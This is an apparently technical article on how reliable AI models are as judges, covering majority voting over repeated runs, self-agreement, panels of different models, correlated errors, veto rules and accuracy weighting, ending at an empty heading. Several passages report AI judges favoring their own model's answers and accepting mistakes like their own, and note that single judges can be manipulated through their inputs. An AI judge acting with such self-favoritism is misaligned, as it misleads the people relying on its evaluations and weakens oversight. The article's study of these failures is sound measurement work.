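Suppose each run gives the right verdict with probability q, independently of the other runs. A majority of three is right when all three runs are right, with probability q³, or when exactly two are, with probability 3q²(1−q). For q = 0.6 this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 0.65. For any odd number of runs n, the probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) qᵏ (1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

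where k is the number of right verdicts and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

Voting strengthens whichever verdict the judge already gives more often. Taking the majority of eleven votes raises a 0.6 chance of being right to 0.75 and lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.25. In the three-term model, votes on identical prompts reduce the noise but not the bias.

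The cases where a single vote is least reliable also require the most votes. Reaching 95% takes about 65 votes at q = 0.6 and more than 400 at q = 0.54.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured this slowdown by drawing random subsets of its 50 trials and checking how often each subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. Three trials were enough to reach 90%, and 11 were enough for 95%. But on the 15 less stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%.

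The reference verdict in this test is the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong and isn't stable on the closest pairs. If a judge's true chance of giving one verdict is 0.54, as a 27–23 split suggests, a new set of 50 trials would favor the other verdict about a quarter of the time. The study's figure of 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" in a 100-question benchmark judged once counts only departures from the judge's usual verdict, so a judge that gave the wrong verdict every time would have none.

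When the judge gives scores, an evaluator can average them instead of counting votes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this with two small models, each of which scores every response three times from 0 to 100. Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of n. It also keeps information that voting discards, since a score just above the threshold and one far above it both count as one vote to accept. If the margin is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation and there is no bias, one run is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 runs is right 75% of the time, and the average of 11 scores is right 80% of the time.

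Small differences between answers still take many runs to detect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by a mean of 0.36 points. A gap of that size would need about 20 scores per answer to exceed its 95% margin of error, and GPT-4o-mini's mean gap of 0.19 points would need nearly 80.

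### What voting does to overall accuracy

You can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy whether voting over repeated runs will improve it. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on a single run. One has an 80% chance of being right on every case, and taking the majority of three runs raises its accuracy to 90%. The other is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a judge is always right on 60% of cases and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others, its accuracy is 76% with one run and 70% with a majority of 11.

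*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two runs per case are enough to bound the gain from voting. The method applies to yes-or-no decisions and needs cases with reference labels. The evaluator counts how often both runs are right, both are wrong, or exactly one is right. Cases with one right run come from noise, which voting can remove, while cases with two wrong runs may come from stable errors, which voting preserves. If exactly one run is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a majority vote of three runs must be more accurate than a single run.

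Suppose both runs are right on 70 cases out of 100, exactly one is right on 22, and both are wrong on 8. Voting helps here because 22 is more than twice 8. By Liu's formulas, three votes would be between 82.7% and 89.0% accurate, compared with 81% for one run. These limits hold only if the counts are exact, so a small sample would widen them.

A steadier judge gains less from repeated votes. If a judge is right 80% of the time and two runs disagree on 5% of cases, about Gemini's flip rate in Ayyagari's study, a majority of three runs has an accuracy between 78.1% and 82.3%. Even an unlimited number of votes couldn't raise it above 85%. Reaching that limit would require all the disagreement to come from 10% of cases, on which the judge is right slightly more than half the time. Voting would then correct the errors a single run makes on those cases, which are about 5% of all verdicts. If the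 judge were right slightly less than half the time on them, unlimited voting would lower accuracy to 75%.

Liu tested the method on two standard language tasks. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. The two-run counts correctly identified settings where voting raised accuracy by more than half a percentage point. They also showed a case where a model with lower single-run accuracy overtook another after voting.

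Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a verifier can change the balance between false accepts and false rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts each good answer with probability 0.9 per run. It accepts the most plausible 30% of bad answers with probability 0.7 and always rejects the rest. One run falsely accepts 21% of the bad answers and falsely rejects 10% of the good ones. A majority vote over 11 runs almost eliminates false rejects but raises false accepts to 28%. If good and bad answers are equally common, overall accuracy rises from 84.5% to 86.2%, but the share of accepted answers that are good falls from 81% to 78%.

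Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that voting lowers the share of good answers among those accepted exactly when it multiplies the false accept rate by a larger factor than the rate at which good answers pass. In this example the factors are 1.32 and 1.11, so the share falls. Iyengar found that LLM judges met the condition on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A developer who uses a verifier to choose answers to publish would care more about the share of accepted answers that are good than about overall accuracy.

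### When self-agreement is evidence of being right

In Ayyagari's results, some judges gave consistent verdicts that can't all be right. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B in all ten runs, while each of the three Claude judges ranked Qwen's higher in all ten of its runs. Gemini may have preferred its own answers, or the judges may have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit. Running any of the judges again couldn't settle which ranking was right.

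When a judge repeats its verdict across runs, that is evidence the verdict is right only if right verdicts are more stable than wrong ones. Suppose a judge's usual verdict is right on 80% of cases, and ten runs all agree on 90% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. A unanimous verdict is then right 86% of the time. If right and wrong verdicts were equally stable, a unanimous verdict would be right only 80% of the time, the same as the usual verdict.

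*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how much more stable right answers are than wrong ones, though in question answering rather than judging. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had models of the GPT-4.1 family answer questions from GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition 50 times each. Ding defined self-agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, then compared it with whether that answer was correct.

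The rank correlation between the two was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that can't solve a problem may give many different wrong answers, which lowers its agreement. GPQA has only three wrong options per question. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one, so repeated wrong verdicts on the same case always match. Self-agreement may therefore be weaker evidence of correctness for a verifier than for a model answering open questions, though Ding didn't test this.

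The most consistent model was among the models most often wrong when their samples agreed. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of its results, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The figure was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was told to reason step by step. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check of Claude models with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

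The GPT-4.1 results are limited because participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that results from different participants are therefore not repeats of one fixed system. Some of GPQA's official answers may also be wrong. Ding reran 48 questions with a recorded model version and a single prompt, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1-mini did but was no more accurate.

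*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for a way to predict, using little computation, which questions would benefit from voting. For the small models tested, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among the first few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token could identify the problems where voting would lower accuracy. This would be expected if stable wrong answers look the same as stable right ones.

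Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the answers had settled. It used 60% fewer samples than the full 50 and had the same error rate. A rule like this only has to predict the final majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Changing the prompt or the order between votes

Repeating an identical prompt and taking the majority vote can't remove a judge's fixed preference for one position. Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. If the better answer comes second in every vote, a majority of 11 votes is right only 15% of the time. If the evaluator randomizes the order before each vote, each vote is right with probability 0.65, the average of the two, and the majority is right 85% of the time.

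Shuffling the order lowers accuracy when the better answer would otherwise come first, because 11 votes in that order would almost always give the right result. But the evaluator doesn't know which answer is better, and choosing one order at random for all 11 votes would give the right result about 57% of the time, compared with 85% for shuffling.

Ding's study shows how much a model's agreement with itself can depend on the order of the options. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 answered 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, 50 times per order. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content across the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Sampling 50 times in one order would not have revealed this instability, because every sample would have had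 the same position effects.

Varying the prompt's wording works the same way, but no set of wordings is guaranteed to balance out as the two orders do. Averaging over several prompts removes the effects that differ between them but keeps any bias they share. It can also lower accuracy if the added prompts are worse than the original.

In practice the gains have been small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared majority votes from three identical requests with majority votes from three requests sent under different conditions, using four models to make decisions about legal documents. On 30 decisions, identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, depending on the model. Varied requests did slightly better, changing it by +0.19 to +1.11 points. That advantage did not persist on 93 further decisions, where varied requests changed accuracy by −1.02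 points for the decision model Jev, −0.65 for Terra and +0.36 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Terra, three varied requests cost more than twice as much as three identical ones.

One possible reason is that many errors persist when the prompt changes. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Usually only two or three people tested each question, so a wider range of prompts might have corrected some of these errors.

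## Panels of different models and their shared errors

Changing the prompt between votes leaves many of a judge's errors in place. Votes from other models might correct more of them, because those models may not share the judge's preferences or gaps in knowledge. A panel helps less when its members are often wrong on the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same probability p of picking the right one, that p is above one half, and that voters err independently. A majority of an odd number of voters is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) point out in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that the result reverses when p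 is below one half.

If nine independent judges are each right 68% of the time, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time. That is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes, which are 0.19, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.03.

Judges can fail the independence condition even without seeing each other's votes, because some cases are harder than others for all of them. Suppose each of the nine judges is right 92% of the time on half of the cases and 44% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 68%. The majority is almost always right on the easy half but only 36% of the time on the hard half, which comes to 68% overall, so the panel is no more accurate than a single judge. For a panel to help on a particular case, its judges need to be right more often than not on that case, not just on average, and that is most in doubt when the case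 is borderline.

### The effective number of votes

The error correlation r measures how far two judges' errors overlap. Each judge is given a 1 for every case it gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same cases.

If k judges all have accuracy p and every pair has the same error correlation, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

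p(1−p)/k × [1 + (k−1)r].

With r = 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. With r = 1, it stays at p(1−p), the variance of a single vote. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of p(1−p)/n, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r).

Nine judges with an error correlation (r) of 0.391 have 9/(1 + 8r), or 2.18, effective votes. Doubling the panel to 18 raises this only to 2.35. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/r, which is 2.56 here.

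The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, and working out how often the majority is right from it requires an assumption about how the errors overlap. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that the chance of a right vote varies from case to case following a beta distribution, with mean p and a spread set by r. On repeated votes by single judges, the independence formula typically missed the majority's accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while their formula missed by less than one. They estimated r from the same votes, so the close fit supports the shape of the formula but doesn't show that it can forecast a new panel's accuracy.

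For nine judges that are each right 68% of the time (p = 0.68) and whose errors are correlated at r = 0.391, the same formula predicts that the majority will be right 71% of the time, compared with 87% if their errors were independent.

### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in a test of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models performed natural language inference on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two hypotheses.

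Each item came with 100 human labels, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference. The 1,000 items from each dataset included equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. For each judge and each level of human disagreement, Kohli measured how often the judge gave each label for each reference label, such as "contradiction". Kohli used those frequencies to simulate nine independent votes on each item and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item.

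| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The simulated accuracy on MNLI is higher than 87% mainly because there are three labels. Wrong votes can split between the two wrong labels, so the right label can win with only four of nine votes.

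The beta formula comes close to the nine judges' results on MNLI. It predicts that all nine would be right on 29% of items and all nine wrong on 5%. Kohli found 29.0% and 5.1% on 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same accuracy would all be right on about 3% of items and would almost never all be wrong.

When all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

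Mixing judges from different model families helped little. Error correlations averaged 0.389 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same developer. Two pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer well, and the gap between same-developer and different-developer pairs was larger on another task, at 0.109. But the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same items, and keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine.

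New wording, a different label order and a higher temperature hardly changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Ambiguous labels and interchangeable raters

Kohli counts a judge as wrong whenever it differs from the most common human label, even when people were nearly evenly divided. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of the human raters had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings, and some of the 22-point shortfall may come from disputable labels. A panel of competent judges, however large, could not be expected to match the human majority 94% of the time on items that split the human raters.

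Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, more than 2.18 but far from nine. Kohli also ran the judges on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed labels for the better answer. The panel had 1.99 effective votes on these pairs and picked the better answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

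The comparison with people is weaker. Kohli estimates that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the model panels. The estimate draws ten labels per item from the pooled human labels, as if the raters were interchangeable, which hides any tendency of particular raters to make the same errors. The reference also favors people because the right answer is defined as the one most of them chose, so the human raters can't collectively be wrong on an item, while the models can.

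### Better than the average judge, no better than the best

The shortfalls are measured against an ideal panel, so a panel that falls short can still be at least as accurate as the single judge it would replace. On MNLI, Kohli's panel of nine judges was 72.0% accurate, which equaled its best judge and was 4.5 points above the judges' average of 67.5%.

A panel can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, even when errors are independent. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five experts are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.68. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the best expert, because the four weaker experts outvote the best one too often. Weighting the votes differently can fix this if someone knows how accurate each voter is.

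*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three question-answering datasets, the judges decided whether an answer matched a human-written reference, and the table shows their agreement with human raters, corrected for chance. For Chatbot Arena, the table shows how well each judge's ranking of models correlated with the ranking from human votes. In both cases 1 is perfect.

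| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. The scores Verga and colleagues list for each member show that the panel also beat its best member on three of the four, though two of those margins are very small. Kohli, however, describes the result as a comparison with the average judge.

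Most of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's weakness at this task. Each of the three small models beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions on its own. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

The panel also reduced favoritism. On one dataset, each judge overrated its own model's answers more than the other judges did. Pooling the votes dilutes a preference that only one member has. Similarly, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that committees of five to seven different models were much harder to manipulate through their inputs than a vulnerable single judge.

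Using the best judge instead of a panel requires knowing which judge is best, and that changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of Kohli's judges on SNLI but third on MNLI, where its accuracy of 68.3% was 3.7 points below the panel's. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges on four datasets, and three different judges ranked first on at least one.

Finding the best judge can also take many labeled cases. On MNLI, the top two judges were 1.7 points apart. If their errors correlate at the panel's average of 0.391, it would take more than 3,000 labeled cases for that gap to exceed its 95% margin of error. But choosing the runner-up by mistake would lose only 1.7 points, so a few hundred labels may be enough to find a judge nearly as good as the best.

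### Juries of small models and juries on borderline items

When the members of a panel are about equally good, no weak member lowers the panel's accuracy, so the panel's results mostly reflect how correlated its members' errors are. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on 64,824 verdicts about whether a solution was correct, with the reference answer provided. They formed all ten possible juries of three from the five most accurate judges, which scored between 88.2% and 89.6%.

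The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The difference is half the standard error Laddha and colleagues report for a single accuracy figure, and they picked the best jury after seeing all ten results. But the juries were not very diverse, because three of the five judges were versions of Phi-4 and the other two of Qwen3. Every jury therefore had at least two members from the same family.

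Phi-4's lead also depended on the task. When the judges scored conversations for overall quality, Phi-4 fell to ninth, and a version of it trained to reason came first.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch built more varied juries, which took the median of scores from several companies' models. On seven sets of cases, no jury was reliably more accurate than the best single judge. In 82 of 83 cases where the decision model Jev was confident but wrong, the median of three stronger LLM judges matched Jev's wrong answer. This could mean that some of the reference labels are wrong, but either way the jury wouldn't have changed Jev's answer in those 82 cases.

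In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested juries on cases chosen to be borderline. They used language models to write and check sentences for experiments on how people understand events. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball on a soccer field. The goalie is clearly plausible and the ballerina clearly implausible. The hockey player is meant to be "somewhat implausible", and human raters disagreed more about sentences of this kind than about any other kind.

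Eleven evaluators, made from six models with and without extended reasoning, classified 30 of these sentences. A jury of the six better evaluators was right on 48%, compared with 57% for its best member. A jury of the other five was right on 33%, compared with 47% for its best member. With only 30 sentences, these gaps are about three and four sentences.

Baghel and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors, but the jury theorem offers a simpler explanation for the weaker group. Each of its members was right less than half the time, so a majority vote would tend to lower their accuracy even if their errors were independent. The better group's members were right between 43% and 57% of the time, which is too close to half for voting to help much. All eleven evaluators got the same five sentences wrong, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors.

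### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers instead of verdicts. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

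They then estimated what makes two models share more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered most. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 13 percentage points more of their wrong answers, while having the same developer added only two points. On the larger leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added five points, a shared developer seven and a shared architecture eight. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes one source of shared errors, but choosing the most accurate model from each company adds another. This fits Kohli's finding that a panel made up of the best judge from each family was less independent than an average panel of seven.

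For accept-or-reject verdicts, where two wrong verdicts always match, the useful question is how often two judges are wrong on the same case. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

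similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical answers. Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models were more similar to each other. The questions' difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't establish a cause. Errors in the answer key could contribute, because very accurate models make few real mistakes, and good models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

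Shared mistakes also affect what a judge accepts. Goel and colleagues found that judges marking answers without a reference solution gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge has no basis for rejecting a mistake it would have made itself, so a panel whose members would all have made that mistake accepts the wrong answer unanimously.

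Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three models amount to 1.18 independent votes. The paper gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions can affect the correlation, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

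Mixing model families reduces the overlap in their errors in some tests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which examined classifiers that read models' internal activations, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but didn't shrink the "blind spot", the paper's term for shared errors that agreement between two models hides.

### What a panel averages out and what it keeps

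The three-term model from earlier extends to panels by splitting each judge's bias in two. One part, B, is common to all the judges on a given case. The other, c, is the judge's own. A judge's score relative to the threshold is then

d + B + c + noise,

where d is the true margin. If the judges' own biases are independent and average zero, taking the mean of many judges' scores shrinks both c and the noise toward zero. The panel's score approaches d + B. Repeating one judge removes only the noise, so a panel of different models has the advantage of also removing c.

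The table shows three cases that all deserve to pass, with c and the noise together having a standard deviation of one point.

| Case | True margin | Shared bias | One judge is right | Average of nine judges is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | +2 | −0.75 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Close, small shared bias | +0.5 | −0.25 | 60% | 77% |
| Close, larger shared bias | +0.5 | −0.75 | 40% | 23% |

The panel's members share a bias of three quarters of a point, but the panel still corrects nearly every error on the clear case. On a close case, the same bias is larger than the margin, so adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

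A panel can partly average out position bias, because judges lean in different directions. The three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested for this bias leaned in opposite directions, averaging only +0.08 on the study's scale from −2 to +2. The error from an attack tuned to fool one judge also belongs mostly in that judge's c, unless the attack works on the other members too.

Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in emotional language sharply reduced the accuracy of both decision models and LLM judges, so a panel that mixed the two would still be sensitive to tone. Kohli's nine judges shared a leaning toward the label "contradiction". This leaning accounts for about half of the 51 MNLI items that all nine got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of the items overall.

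For some borderline cases, whether the models share a bias depends on which human examiners are right, and people haven't decided that. Most of the models that marked the Thai exam answer C1 gave it marks close to those of the lenient examiners. If the Bar Council decided that the strict examiner was right, a panel drawn from those models would still pass C1 almost every time.

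## Voting rules, weights and discussion among judges

The three bar examiners gave answer C1 marks of 1, 7 and 8. With a pass mark of 5, C1 passes if the majority decides and fails if one rejection is enough. The choice between these rules matters only when the votes are split, which is most likely on borderline cases.

### How many rejections it should take

Suppose three verifiers err independently, and each accepts 20% of bad cases and rejects 10% of good ones. If one rejection is enough to fail a case, a bad case passes only when all three accept it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a good case fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. Requiring all three to reject passes more bad cases and fails fewer good ones than one verifier would. Majority voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than one verifier, though it stops fewer bad cases than the one-rejection rule.

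| The panel rejects when | False accepts, independent errors | False rejects, independent errors | False accepts, error correlation 0.4 | False rejects, error correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any verifier rejects | 0.8% | 27.1% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| At least two reject | 10.4% | 2.8% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| All three reject | 48.8% | 0.1% | 37.3% | 4.1% |
| One verifier alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

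The last two columns use a correlation of 0.4, which is about the average that Kohli measured among nine judges. In this model, the three verifiers all give the same verdict on a random 40% of cases, with the error rates of a single verifier, and err independently on the rest. Every figure therefore moves 40% of the way back to the single verifier's. The single veto lets through about ten times as many bad cases as it would with independent verifiers. It also rejects fewer good cases, because the verifiers' mistaken rejections fall on the same cases more often.

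The best rule depends on how common bad cases are and how harmful each type of error is. If 20% of cases are bad and the verifiers err independently, switching from majority voting to the single veto prevents about 19 false accepts per 1,000 cases and adds about 194 false rejects. The switch is worthwhile only if a false accept is more than ten times as harmful as a false reject. An auditor looking for dangerous behavior might accept that trade-off, but an exam board probably wouldn't.

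### Judges that accept almost everything

The best voting rule also depends on whether the judges lean toward accepting or rejecting. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that strongly favored accepting. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled the 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 7.6% of them invalid.

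Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates would be right on 90.6% of items, while one that accepted everything would be right on 92.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

In a study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items.

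They chose the threshold of four for a different purpose, to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The veto's worst error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The veto does well here partly because its two kinds of error mostly cancel out. On the 5,973 items, its rates imply about 313 false accepts and 248 false rejects, so the total number of accepted items is nearly right. It is much weaker as a filter for individual items, because nearly two thirds of the roughly 388 items it would reject would be valid.

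Lowering the threshold further would catch more invalid items, but no voting rule could have caught the roughly 26% that all 14 judges missed. Letting a single rejection veto an item would catch the other 74%, but it could also reject up to 42% of the valid items, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of them.

Missing votes mattered as much as the threshold. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were unusable, mostly because a judge's output didn't match the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid", so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. The rule's worst error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired most of the gaps. The veto counted only actual rejections, so the gaps hardly affected it.

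For estimating a model's overall quality, Jain and colleagues also corrected for the judges' leanings directly. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, then

share accepted = g × (judge's acceptance rate for valid items) + (1 − g) × (its acceptance rate for invalid items).

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid items, and it accepts 94% of a new model's feedback. These rates imply that about 90% of the feedback is valid. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the acceptance rate, and a rate of 93% would lower it to 86%. The researchers therefore fitted all 14 judges and 14 models at once, using 196 acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns, and penalized solutions that departed from the human labels.

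Without any labels, this regression had a worst error of 15.8 points. With one model's feedback labeled, it matched the best voting rule, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. Labeling even one model's feedback meant labeling roughly 900 to 1,200 items. Fitting on five models left only one for testing, so the 1.2 points is an average of errors on single models, while the veto's 2.8 points is its worst error on six, and the regression's real advantage may be smaller than the difference between them. The regression also corrects only the overall share of valid feedback and can't be used to identify which items are invalid.

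### Weighting judges by their accuracy

The minority veto gives a rejection more influence than an acceptance but treats all judges alike. Weights can reflect both the verdict and the judge. If judges err independently, the evidence in each vote is

- for an acceptance, ln[(1 − false reject rate) / false accept rate]
- for a rejection, ln[(1 − false accept rate) / false reject rate].

The panel adds up the weighted acceptances, subtracts the weighted rejections, and compares the result with a threshold that depends on how common valid items are. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid items, an acceptance has a weight of 0.25 and a rejection 1.83, so one rejection offsets about seven acceptances. With 14 such judges and 7.6% of items invalid, three rejections would make an item more likely invalid than valid, which is close to the threshold of four that worked best for Jain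 and colleagues. A majority vote is a poor rule for judges of this kind because it gives acceptances and rejections equal weight.

When a judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases, both formulas reduce to ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the judge's accuracy. In the earlier five-expert example from Abramowitz and colleagues, the best expert was right 90% of the time and a simple majority 82%. The best expert's weight is 2.20 and the other four weights add up to 2.06, so the weighted panel always follows the best expert. It is therefore right 90% of the time, which is better than the simple majority but no better than the best expert alone.

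Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested accuracy weights with GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as judges. The judges marked other models' answers to law and business questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. Majority voting reached the right verdict 84.7% of the time, and accuracy weighting 88.1%.

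With three judges, a weighted vote differs from a simple majority only if one judge has more than half of the total weight and so decides every case alone. Otherwise, any two judges outvote the third. Unless the panel used a cutoff other than half the weight, the gain of 3.4 points came from letting one judge decide. The main comparison doesn't include the best judge on its own, so it doesn't show whether the panel was needed.

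### Estimating accuracy without labels

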